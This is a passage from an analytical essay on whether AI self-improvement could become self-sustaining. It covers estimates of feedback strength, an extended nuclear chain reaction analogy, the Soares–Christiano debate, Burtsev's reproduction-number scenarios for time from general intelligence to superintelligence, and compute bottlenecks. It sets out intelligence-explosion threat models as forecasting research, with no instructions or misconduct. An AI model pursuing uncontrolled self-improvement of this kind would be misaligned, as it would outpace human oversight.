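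Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the time of the earlier model, when studies disagreed about whether it helped at all. For the later model, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds only about 48 per cent to research effort, less than the 100 per cent needed. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.56.

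The choice of index doesn't affect this conclusion. If Epoch halved every point, the threshold and the estimate would both halve. The other choices affect it a great deal.

Other researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been improving 3.5-fold or even tenfold a year once improvements after pretraining are included. If it improved tenfold while research effort tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The estimate of 9 per cent would exceed that, so AI progress would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be about 23 per cent. Outsiders can't settle this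 without knowing how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

The threshold also holds only if better algorithms are worth the same as more compute. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, an improvement found while compute stays fixed may be worth less than past data imply.

Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 per cent figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and research requires more than people's work, so making people four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4 per cent a point. The fourfold figure also came from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the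 16 points are counted up to a different model.

But an average over 16 points may not reflect the latest ones. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be twice as high, and above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite this same calculation, though, so their view isn't independent support.

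Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the feedback loop was probably too weak on average to outweigh diminishing returns, though it seems to have been getting stronger. The calculation can't rule out that it has since become strong enough. Better data from the companies would help answer this more than a better model of the loop would.

### What the condition requires

Computer chips show why a feedback loop isn't enough. According to estimates that Eth and Davidson cite, the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for the graphics chips used for AI. Those returns are higher than almost any estimate for AI software. With a return of 5, a 1 per cent improvement in chips needed to add only 0.2 per cent to research effort for progress to sustain itself. The industry's constant need for more researchers suggests that better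 chips added less than that. The LessWrong commenter who made the claim about every improving system didn't account for how much each improvement adds to research effort.

Acceleration doesn't need a fine-tuned value either, since any λ above β produces it. Davidson and Houlden's median values and the averages that Chan and colleagues use both exceed this threshold, though by very different margins. Steady exponential growth does require λ to equal β exactly, but it could last if people kept correcting the pace. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might slow AI research when it seemed too fast and loosen the rules when it seemed too slow, much as they tightened and relaxed COVID-19 restrictions.

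The same AI system can be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. A company with many easy improvements still to make needs less help from AI to keep accelerating than one that has already made them. A feedback loop that crosses the threshold may also later become too weak to stay above it, because r falls as software approaches its limits.

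## How far the nuclear chain reaction comparison holds

The threshold at which AI's feedback outweighs diminishing returns closely resembles the threshold for a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction is much easier to produce than a bomb, but people who use the comparison to argue that recursive self-improvement needs very special conditions are usually thinking of a bomb.

### Neutrons, critical mass and delay

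A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, a process called fission. Each fission releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape from the material or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another, so it is the reproduction number of this loop. If k is below 1, the material is subcritical and every chain of fissions eventually dies out. If k is exactly 1, the material is critical and the chain keeps going. If k is above 1, the material is supercritical and the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

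A tiny change in k matters because its effect compounds over many generations of neutrons. Over 10,000 generations, a k of 1.001 multiplies the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a k of 0.999 leaves only about 0.005% of them. In a 2021 conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky used this gap to argue that smooth causes can have very abrupt effects. Christiano expected AI progress to speed up more gradually.

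Yudkowsky's numbers are right, but the gap between k just above 1 and k just below 1 becomes large only over thousands of generations. If each cycle of AI development takes six months, a decade contains only 20 generations. Over that period, a k of 1.001 adds 2 per cent to a gain and a k of 0.999 removes 2 per cent, changes too small to notice. A dramatic change within ten years would require k to rise well above 1 (at 1.2, it multiplies a gain by 38 over 20 generations) or the cycles to become much shorter.

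Whether k reaches 1 depends partly on size. Fissions happen throughout a ball of uranium, but neutrons escape only through its surface. A ball with twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass, the amount of material at which k reaches 1, is roughly 50 kilograms for a bare ball of highly enriched uranium. It is lower if a surrounding layer reflects neutrons back in or if the metal is compressed.

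Most of the new neutrons appear almost instantly, but fewer than one in a hundred come out seconds or minutes later, as the fragments of split atoms decay. These delayed neutrons slow the reaction down. Reactor physics notes on nuceng.ca (2004), a teaching site, give the time between neutron generations in one type of reactor as 0.001 seconds if delayed neutrons are ignored. Half a per cent of its neutrons arrive about 32 seconds late on average, which lengthens the average cycle to 0.16 seconds. At that pace, 10,000 generations take about 27 minutes instead of ten seconds, so an operator has time to react.

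The delay helps only while the reaction depends on those late neutrons. Once k exceeds 1 by more than their share, about 0.65 per cent for uranium, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. With a prompt cycle of 0.001 seconds and a k of 1.01, the number of neutrons would grow about thirtyfold every second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, stresses how narrow the margin is between a useful reactor and one that explodes. Such an explosion can wreck a reactor, but it releases far less energy than a bomb because the fuel melts or scatters before much of it splits.

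### What happens below the threshold

One LessWrong commenter took the comparison further than the physics allows, claiming that nothing happens with uranium below weapons grade. The commenter likened the language models of the time to uranium that isn't enriched enough. On this view, the models could write code that sometimes ran, but their first attempts to improve AI would fail, so there would be no second round of improvement.

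Enrico Fermi's pile, which achieved the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, ran on natural uranium, according to the European Nuclear Society. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily, while weapons-grade uranium contains around 90 per cent. Fermi made up for the low grade with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the pile contained over six tons of uranium metal, 34 tons of uranium oxide and almost 400 tons of graphite as the moderator. It had no radiation shielding or cooling system, and cadmium-coated rods held the reaction back by absorbing neutrons.

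Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod in stages. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes how the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would now keep climbing. It did, with k at 1.0006 and the count doubling every two minutes. The Department of Energy reports that the pile ran for 28 minutes, long enough for a 16,000-fold rise if the doubling continued throughout, but Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says that it was critical for only 4.5 minutes. Both put its output at about half a watt.

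The earlier readings levelled off because the pile was still subcritical. Uranium releases a few neutrons on its own, and each starts a chain that dies out. If a source adds S neutrons in every cycle, the total settles at S ÷ (1 − k). The table shows the result for a source of 1,000 neutrons per cycle and a cycle of 0.2 seconds, the rounded figure that nuceng.ca uses.

| k | Neutrons once the total settles | Cycles to get within 1 per cent | Time |
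|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 7 | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 44 | 9 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 459 | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 4,603 | 15 minutes |

Even below the critical threshold, a pile with a k of 0.99 holds a hundred times as many neutrons as the source supplies in each cycle, but the reaction would die out without the source.

In AI development, human researchers are the source. If each improvement they make leads to half an improvement in the next cycle, a quarter in the one after that and so on, AI doubles the value of their work without being able to replace them. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength at 0.56 between early 2025 and mid-2026. If that figure works like k, each outside improvement eventually produced about 2.3 improvements in total, including itself. People at an AI company could therefore see a large benefit from AI and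 still be some way from a self-sustaining loop.

Physicists can also locate the threshold from readings taken below it. As k approaches 1, the neutron count grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − k), so a plot of the inverse of the count against the amount of material added falls towards zero at the critical point. Fermi had calculated that his pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits this understanding, rather than any safety equipment, with preventing a disaster, and argues that nobody understands AI nearly as well. That is a fair point about forecasting, but it doesn't tell us whether the threshold for AI is easy or hard to reach.

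### A reactor that nobody designed

A nuclear reactor has also formed naturally. In 1972 the French physicist Francis Perrin examined uranium ore from Oklo, in Gabon, that contained 0.717 per cent uranium-235 instead of the usual 0.720 per cent. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Bulletin (2018), Perrin and his colleagues then found fission products in the ore and concluded that a chain reaction had taken place underground about two billion years earlier.

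Several conditions had to coincide for the natural reactor at Oklo to start. Uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so it once made up a larger share of the ore. Scientific American's *Nature's Nuclear Reactors* estimates that the share two billion years ago was about 3.6 per cent, close to the level in the fuel of many modern power stations. The deposits were also rich and thick enough, and groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction. *Oklo natural reactor*, from the German nuclear safety research organisation GRS, adds that the ore contained no strong neutron absorbers such as cadmium. The reaction stopped for good once it had used up enough of the uranium-235.

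Oklo shows that a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction can arise naturally. It also gives some support to the view that special conditions are needed, because it is the only natural reactor anyone has found. The IAEA Bulletin says that erosion or movement of the Earth's crust may have destroyed others, so one known case is a poor guide to how often they formed. Natural reactors can no longer form, because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to start a reaction in today's natural uranium. Fermi therefore needed hundreds of tons of purified graphite to slow the neutrons in his reactor, as groundwater had done at Oklo.

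### Why a bomb is harder

A bomb needs a k far above 1 before the core flies apart. In nearly pure uranium-235, each generation of fast neutrons takes around ten billionths of a second. If the number of fissions doubles every generation, a single neutron can lead to a kilogram of uranium splitting in about 80 generations, or less than a millionth of a second.

Nearly all the energy comes from the last few of those generations. If the reaction ends five generations early, the weapon releases about 3 per cent of the energy it otherwise would. As the core heats, it expands, more neutrons escape and k drops below 1, so the designers have to bring the material together very quickly and hold it together for as long as they can. If they are too slow, a stray neutron starts the chain early and the device blows itself apart in a fizzle.

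An intelligence explosion that runs its course before anyone can intervene would be the AI equivalent of a bomb, while a self-improvement loop that merely sustains itself is more like Fermi's pile. Evidence that a bomb requires precise engineering therefore bears on whether an explosion needs special conditions, but much less on whether a self-sustaining loop does. The forum commenter who compared recursive self-improvement to building a nuclear weapon did not distinguish between the two.

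People also sometimes confuse the chain reaction with the invention of nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That leap came mainly from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with no source in between, and critical mass had little to do with it. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, so even if the power of nuclear weapons had grown steadily from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI to this jump between energy sources. The history of the bomb is therefore a poor reason to expect abrupt AI progress, whether or not the chain reaction comparison holds.

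### If fissile material had been for sale

The same forum commenter had also imagined industry selling fissile material by the gram, and thought experimenters would then have built a reactor and eventually a bomb.

The first part of this argument is convincing. Less than a kilogram of uranium-235 can become critical when dissolved in water, which acts as a moderator. Workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, accidentally caused this in 1999 by pouring too much enriched uranium solution into a tank. The chain reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours and killed two of them. People who could buy enriched uranium freely would almost certainly have discovered the chain reaction, and some would have discovered it through a similar accident.

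But the thought experiment assumes enriched uranium, and enrichment was one of the most expensive parts of the wartime bomb project. People would have learned little from grams of natural uranium, because Fermi needed about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide to sustain a chain reaction. A reactor does produce plutonium, as the commenter noted, but somebody still has to extract it and design a device that compresses it evenly within millionths of a second. About thirty countries operate nuclear power stations, while only nine have nuclear weapons. This difference shows that reactors needn't lead to bombs, but it can't show how hard the last step is, because much of it is due to treaties and political choices.

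The comparison with AI chips works better than the one with natural uranium. Companies sold powerful graphics chips for other purposes, at first mainly video games, and researchers then discovered how useful they were for training neural networks. Once this main ingredient was on sale, many people had a reason to experiment with it. This supports the claim that many development paths lead to a feedback loop. It isn't evidence that the loop will be explosive, because a nuclear explosion required work that nobody would have done by accident.

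### Fuel, neutrons and fire

Fission differs from self-improvement in a way that affects the argument. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a nuclear pile has two separate quantities: the amount and arrangement of the fuel, which determine k, and the number of neutrons. Only the number of neutrons grows out of control, and it has no effect on whether the pile is critical. In the simplest models of self-improvement, the only quantity is intelligence, which produces more of itself. The commenter thought fire might be a better comparison, because a fire either has enough heat to keep going or it doesn't.

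A burst of extra neutrons cannot make a subcritical pile self-sustaining, because the burst dies away and leaves the multiplication factor k unchanged. In a fire, the heat that spreads also determines whether the fire can keep spreading, so a large spark can start a fire where a small one would go out. If AI research is like fire, one large breakthrough or a year of heavy spending might push it over the threshold for self-sustaining improvement. If it is like fission, the same spending would speed up research only while it lasted, and to cross the threshold companies would have to change how research feeds back into later research.

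The objection is sound, but it overstates how fixed k is. In a working reactor, k changes as the fuel heats up and burns, so the number of neutrons affects k indirectly. AI development has similar effects. The loop strengthens as models become able to do a larger share of the research, and weakens as the easy discoveries run out.

A pile with a constant k above 1 grows at a constant percentage rate, whereas in Jones's growth equation the percentage rate itself rises when the loop is above the threshold. In this respect, crossing the threshold could have a larger effect than the nuclear comparison suggests.

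Yudkowsky called the analogy "inexact" when he told the story of Fermi's pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, because improvements, unlike neutrons, are all different. He suggested ignoring those differences and asking for the average multiplication factor. One reader objected that the story didn't identify any mistake in Hanson's reasoning. Fermi knew in advance where the threshold was because he had a precise theory, and in this debate Hanson was the one claiming to have a well-established theory. Another reader answered that Hanson had only a rough line through a few historical events, and that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model that could supply numbers either. Both readers were right that Yudkowsky had no theory like Fermi's in 2008, and the second was right that Hanson didn't have one either.

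### The exchange between Soares and Christiano

The disagreement over k came up again in 2022, after Soares and Bensinger's *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* defended the earlier focus on the subject. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He and Bensinger argued that the idea was mainly a reply to people who thought AI could never far exceed human ability, and that AI might do extraordinary things before it did much to improve itself. One reader thought this misrepresented the history, because the institute had once planned to build a self-improving "seed AI" itself.

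Christiano replied that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to picture a moment when k passes 1. In that picture, early AI can improve only some parts of its own design and soon runs out of easy gains. Then a single innovation lets it improve enough parts for progress to accelerate without human help, while the rest of the world still looks much as it does today.

He expected AI research to speed up over years, because people would go on adding value in some parts of the work after AI had taken over others. He also saw no reason for AI to be unusually good at improving AI, which is one of many jobs that people do. He guessed that AI would become superhuman at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it became superhuman at AI research, though he described this guess as made up. He predicted that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would already be earning at least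 hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields.

On this view, k rises above 1 well before takeoff, the period when AI progress becomes extremely fast, and nothing special happens when it does. Growth is already accelerating but still slow by human standards, so forecasters can extrapolate from the pace of ordinary research. Another participant in the thread similarly wrote that even very weak systems can have a k above 1 and that what matters is how long each improvement takes.

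Soares largely conceded the point about k. He said that recursive self-improvement wasn't central to his disagreement with Christiano, and guessed that he and Yudkowsky had at times confused its threshold with others. He had in mind whatever threshold humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. In his account, natural selection was improving brains as usual when it happened to push our ancestors past a point where a different process, neither natural selection nor self-improvement, took over and drove rapid progress. He expected similar shocks to happen again. He thought AI might cross such a threshold before the one for recursive self-improvement, because a huge and opaque neural network is harder to redesign than a simple program. Self-improvement would then add to the effects.

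Someone in the thread also challenged this, asking whether the whole argument came down to generalising from chimpanzees and humans. A defender of Soares's view added that ideas in science often fall into place suddenly, and that starting a new field is a bigger step than extending an old one. The defender also argued that humans never evolved separate abilities for astrophysics and biochemistry, yet both fields appeared within a few centuries of each other, so an AI that can do one science may soon be able to do them all.

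These reasons make jumps in ability plausible, but they are not evidence that any jump makes improvement self-sustaining. Soares's reply in effect moves the debate away from recursive self-improvement. If he is right, AI could change the world abruptly even with k below 1, just as AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without redesigning itself.

Christiano's description of gradual automation matches what AI companies had done by 2026, when models were writing code and running experiments alongside human researchers. His claim that k passes 1 early is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 is evidence against that claim if they and Christiano define k the same way. But they were estimating the main loop through AI research, and Christiano also includes the loops through the wider economy.

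### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev developed a model in 2026 that keeps k separate from capability but lets it change as capability rises, which answers much of the objection about fuel and neutrons. Capability here means how cheaply a company can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The strength of the loop is:

reproduction number = closure × gain ÷ hardening

Gain is how much a small rise in capability would increase the productivity of later research if the company could use all of AI's contribution. Closure is the fraction of that contribution that reaches the next system after losses in testing, integration and training. Hardening is how much a small rise in capability reduces the productivity of later research because the easy improvements have already been made.

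Suppose gain is 3, hardening is 2 and closure is 0.5. The reproduction number is then 0.75, and small gains fade over successive cycles. If the company finds a quicker way to check and integrate what its AI produces, and closure rises to 0.8, the number becomes 1.2 and small gains grow, even though the AI itself hasn't changed. Humans may still be checking everything, because closure measures how much of the work gets through, regardless of who checks it. A fully automated system would have low closure if most of its results failed their tests.

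Spending doesn't appear in the formula. If a company doubles its research effort, it makes gains twice as fast but also uses up easy improvements twice as fast, so the balance between them stays the same. In the nuclear comparison, the extra effort is a stronger neutron source in a pile with the same k. This holds in the simplest version of the model, but Burtsev notes that more compute could also raise closure or strengthen the gain, for example by letting researchers test more of the AI's ideas.

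To see what the loop might do over time, Burtsev put capability on a scale from 0, where AI is now, to 1, the limit of the current research approach. Artificial general intelligence is at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Closure starts at one half and rises as AI improves, while hardening starts at 2 and grows without limit near the top of the scale. It takes half a year for an improvement to feed back into research. The scenarios differ only in the gain:

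| Scenario | Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence | Years between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

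These parameters are illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the gain, the hardening or how closure rises with capability, and Burtsev chose values to produce clearly different outcomes. The 24 years without feedback serve only to set a timescale. They come from surveys in which experts' median dates for human-level AI were 2047 and 2050.

Even so, the scenarios help show how the parts of the model interact. In the smooth scaling scenario, the loop never comes close to the threshold, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than it would with no feedback. Feedback that doesn't sustain itself can still have a large effect, as in a subcritical pile.

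The scenario weakly above the threshold illustrates what Burtsev means by an invisible onset. The reproduction number starts at 0.75, passes 1 when capability is at about 0.11, and drops back below 1 at about 0.30, well before general intelligence. During this whole period, capability rises at an almost constant pace because growing feedback and growing difficulty nearly cancel out, so a plot of capability would show no sign that the reproduction number had passed 1.

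Whether the reproduction number passes 1 also makes little difference in this example. With a gain of 2.8 instead of 3, it would peak just below 1, and the equations put general intelligence only about half a year later and superintelligence about two years later. This supports Christiano's view that passing 1 is not a special event, at least when the loop passes it slowly and by a small amount. But with a gain of 15, the number starts at 3.75, and the step from general intelligence to superintelligence takes less than six months.

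Every loop in the table that rises above 1 later falls below it again. As capability approaches the limit of the research approach, hardening grows until it outweighs any fixed gain. In the temporary takeoff scenario, this fall happens between general intelligence and superintelligence, and in the rapid transition only after both. AI keeps the capability it has gained by then. Raising the limit could start another episode, so progress might come in several bursts separated by slower periods. The eventual decline comes from the assumption that each approach has a limit, so the model can't be used to determine whether real approaches have limits, or how far away they are.

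### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees, so an improvement at one can speed up research at others. Burtsev represents this with a table of how strongly each company's gains feed into its own later research and into that of the others. The reproduction number of the whole group is the table's largest eigenvalue, which economists also use to measure the overall strength of linked loops.

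If three identical laboratories each had a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, the gains of each would fade in isolation. If each also received 0.2 from each of the other two, a gain that all three shared would return 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 in the next cycle. This is above the threshold of 1, so the gain would grow.

Burtsev compares three such groups, again with illustrative numbers. In the first, closed laboratories share little, the leader's own loop is exactly at 1, and superintelligence comes 6.1 years after general intelligence. In the second, every laboratory is below 1 but they share a great deal, and the interval falls to 2.8 years despite 20 per cent less research effort. In the third, rival blocs put in 20 per cent more effort than the first group but take a full year to absorb one another's advances. They reach general intelligence soonest, after 9.0 years, compared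 with 10.4 for the closed laboratories and 9.8 for the open ones, but take about 4.4 more years to reach superintelligence. In these examples, sharing shortens the interval to superintelligence more than extra effort does, although extra effort does more to bring general intelligence sooner.

Real companies do seem to learn a lot from one another. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American advances, though this is evidence of learning in only one direction. The figure for one company's loop could therefore be below 1 while the figure for the whole industry was above 1. The estimate of 0.56 doesn't show whether this is happening, because it combines growth rates for the whole industry with a survey of staff at one company.

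## What can stop or slow the loop after it starts

A feedback loop that has crossed the threshold can still slow or stop if it runs short of something it needs, such as chips. AI systems may come to produce ideas far faster than people do, but testing most of those ideas requires training models, which takes chips. If a company's AI workforce grows a thousandfold while its stock of chips stays the same, most of the new workers may be left waiting for results.

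### How fixed compute can cap the pace of research

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas and electricity can in heating a house. They are complements if a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other. A bicycle factory with ten thousand frames and two hundred wheels can build only one hundred bicycles.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies:

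Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Suppose the pace of software progress is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute and L is the labour of AI researchers, all measured so that today's value is 1. The equal weights are an assumption. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, this limit is 2^5, or 32, so software progress could never be more than about 30 times as fast as today, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

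The formula gives these values for the pace of progress when compute stays fixed:

| AI labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. One study of American manufacturing estimated ρ at about −0.4. Epoch researchers used that figure to argue that a shortage of compute would end any software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

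Once research effort nears its ceiling, it barely rises however many AI researchers the company adds, so progress slows even if λ exceeds β.

### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, though some of his reasons are stronger than others. Economists have mostly estimated ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. A doubling is a poor guide to changes that large. In the top row of the table, it raises the pace by about 40 per cent in every column, even though the pace eventually levels off below 6 times its starting level in one column and rises without limit in another.

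The economic estimates also count workers without allowing for them becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because industries need time to invent ways of working that suit a new balance of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. That is possible, but they would have to test the new methods on the same chips.

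He puts more weight on the point that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment uses. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and the number of experiments would then grow together, and the ceiling in the table would disappear.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't make more of these experiments possible. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of them over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down, so he concludes that large experiments can't have been the bottleneck. His argument works only if the progress in those years came from researchers' new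 discoveries.

Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every piece of software involved. A company could also choose whichever route to better AI needed the least compute, such as improving the tools around a model. These are judgements about what AI researchers could achieve, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic might still believe in a low ceiling. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

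### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each observation included estimates of the number of employees, their wages, the price of compute and the amount used.

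The aim was to find the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 when they measured compute by the number of calculations, so chips and researchers looked like strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used for training. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

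The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of a calculation fell. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute, which means they were using it in place of other things if compute is priced by the calculation, but that they probably couldn't do without it if it is priced by the experiment.

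The condition for explosive growth depends on which value of σ is right. If σ is above 1, λ still has to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1 and compute and labour have equal weight, half of λ has to exceed β. The average values given earlier, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, meet the first condition but not the second. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

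The data can't support firm conclusions. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report about OpenAI's compute in 2024, which said research used a third as much as training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation that produced the −0.10 estimate. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that puts experiments at 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute, which implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would distort both results.

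### Gains that appear only at large scale

Better evidence about where past progress came from would help settle whether large experiments matter. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this by removing well-known innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the innovations together made training only 7.9 times more efficient.

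Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. The researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to an early form of the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for another factor of 3.7. Together, these changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

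A single invention from 2017 could therefore have produced larger savings every year simply because companies kept training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. AI researchers working with a fixed amount of compute would lose this source of progress. Estimates of r would also be too high, as Chan and colleagues suspected. Davidson's answer about near-frontier experiments becomes much weaker, because efficiency could have kept rising while researchers discovered little.

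The finding depends on extrapolating the LSTM's performance to training runs about 100,000 times larger than any the researchers tested, and their models had at most 29 million parameters. They also admit that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs but explain it differently. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that worked best on small runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for such algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Progress could then continue on fixed compute, although nobody knows how many of these algorithms exist.

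### Progress from better data

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, use other models to write more, and buy large numbers of practice tasks. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

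Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the training compute. These savings depend on someone having already trained the larger model, although they look like rapid software progress. Distillation reproduces existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't give developers a way to surpass their best model.

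Other improvements in data could avoid the compute bottleneck. If AI systems can write better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, each new model could help improve the training of the next without a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI could automate some of this work, while filtering web text looks more like a one-off gain. Nobody has shown how much models can improve through better data at a fixed level of compute.

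Ho concludes that earlier forecasts of a software explosion made two errors with opposite effects. They assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, but his best guess is tenfold, and the faster fall makes an explosion more likely. They also ignored the contribution of larger training runs, and accounting for it makes an explosion less likely. Overall, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, and he gives roughly a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. This is inside Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent, so the two disagree more about the reasons than about the outcome.

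### Experiments on the compute bottleneck

Company records can't separate the effects of compute and labour well, because companies increased both at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they offer two cheaper versions. In one, AI agents replace human researchers. In the other, managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

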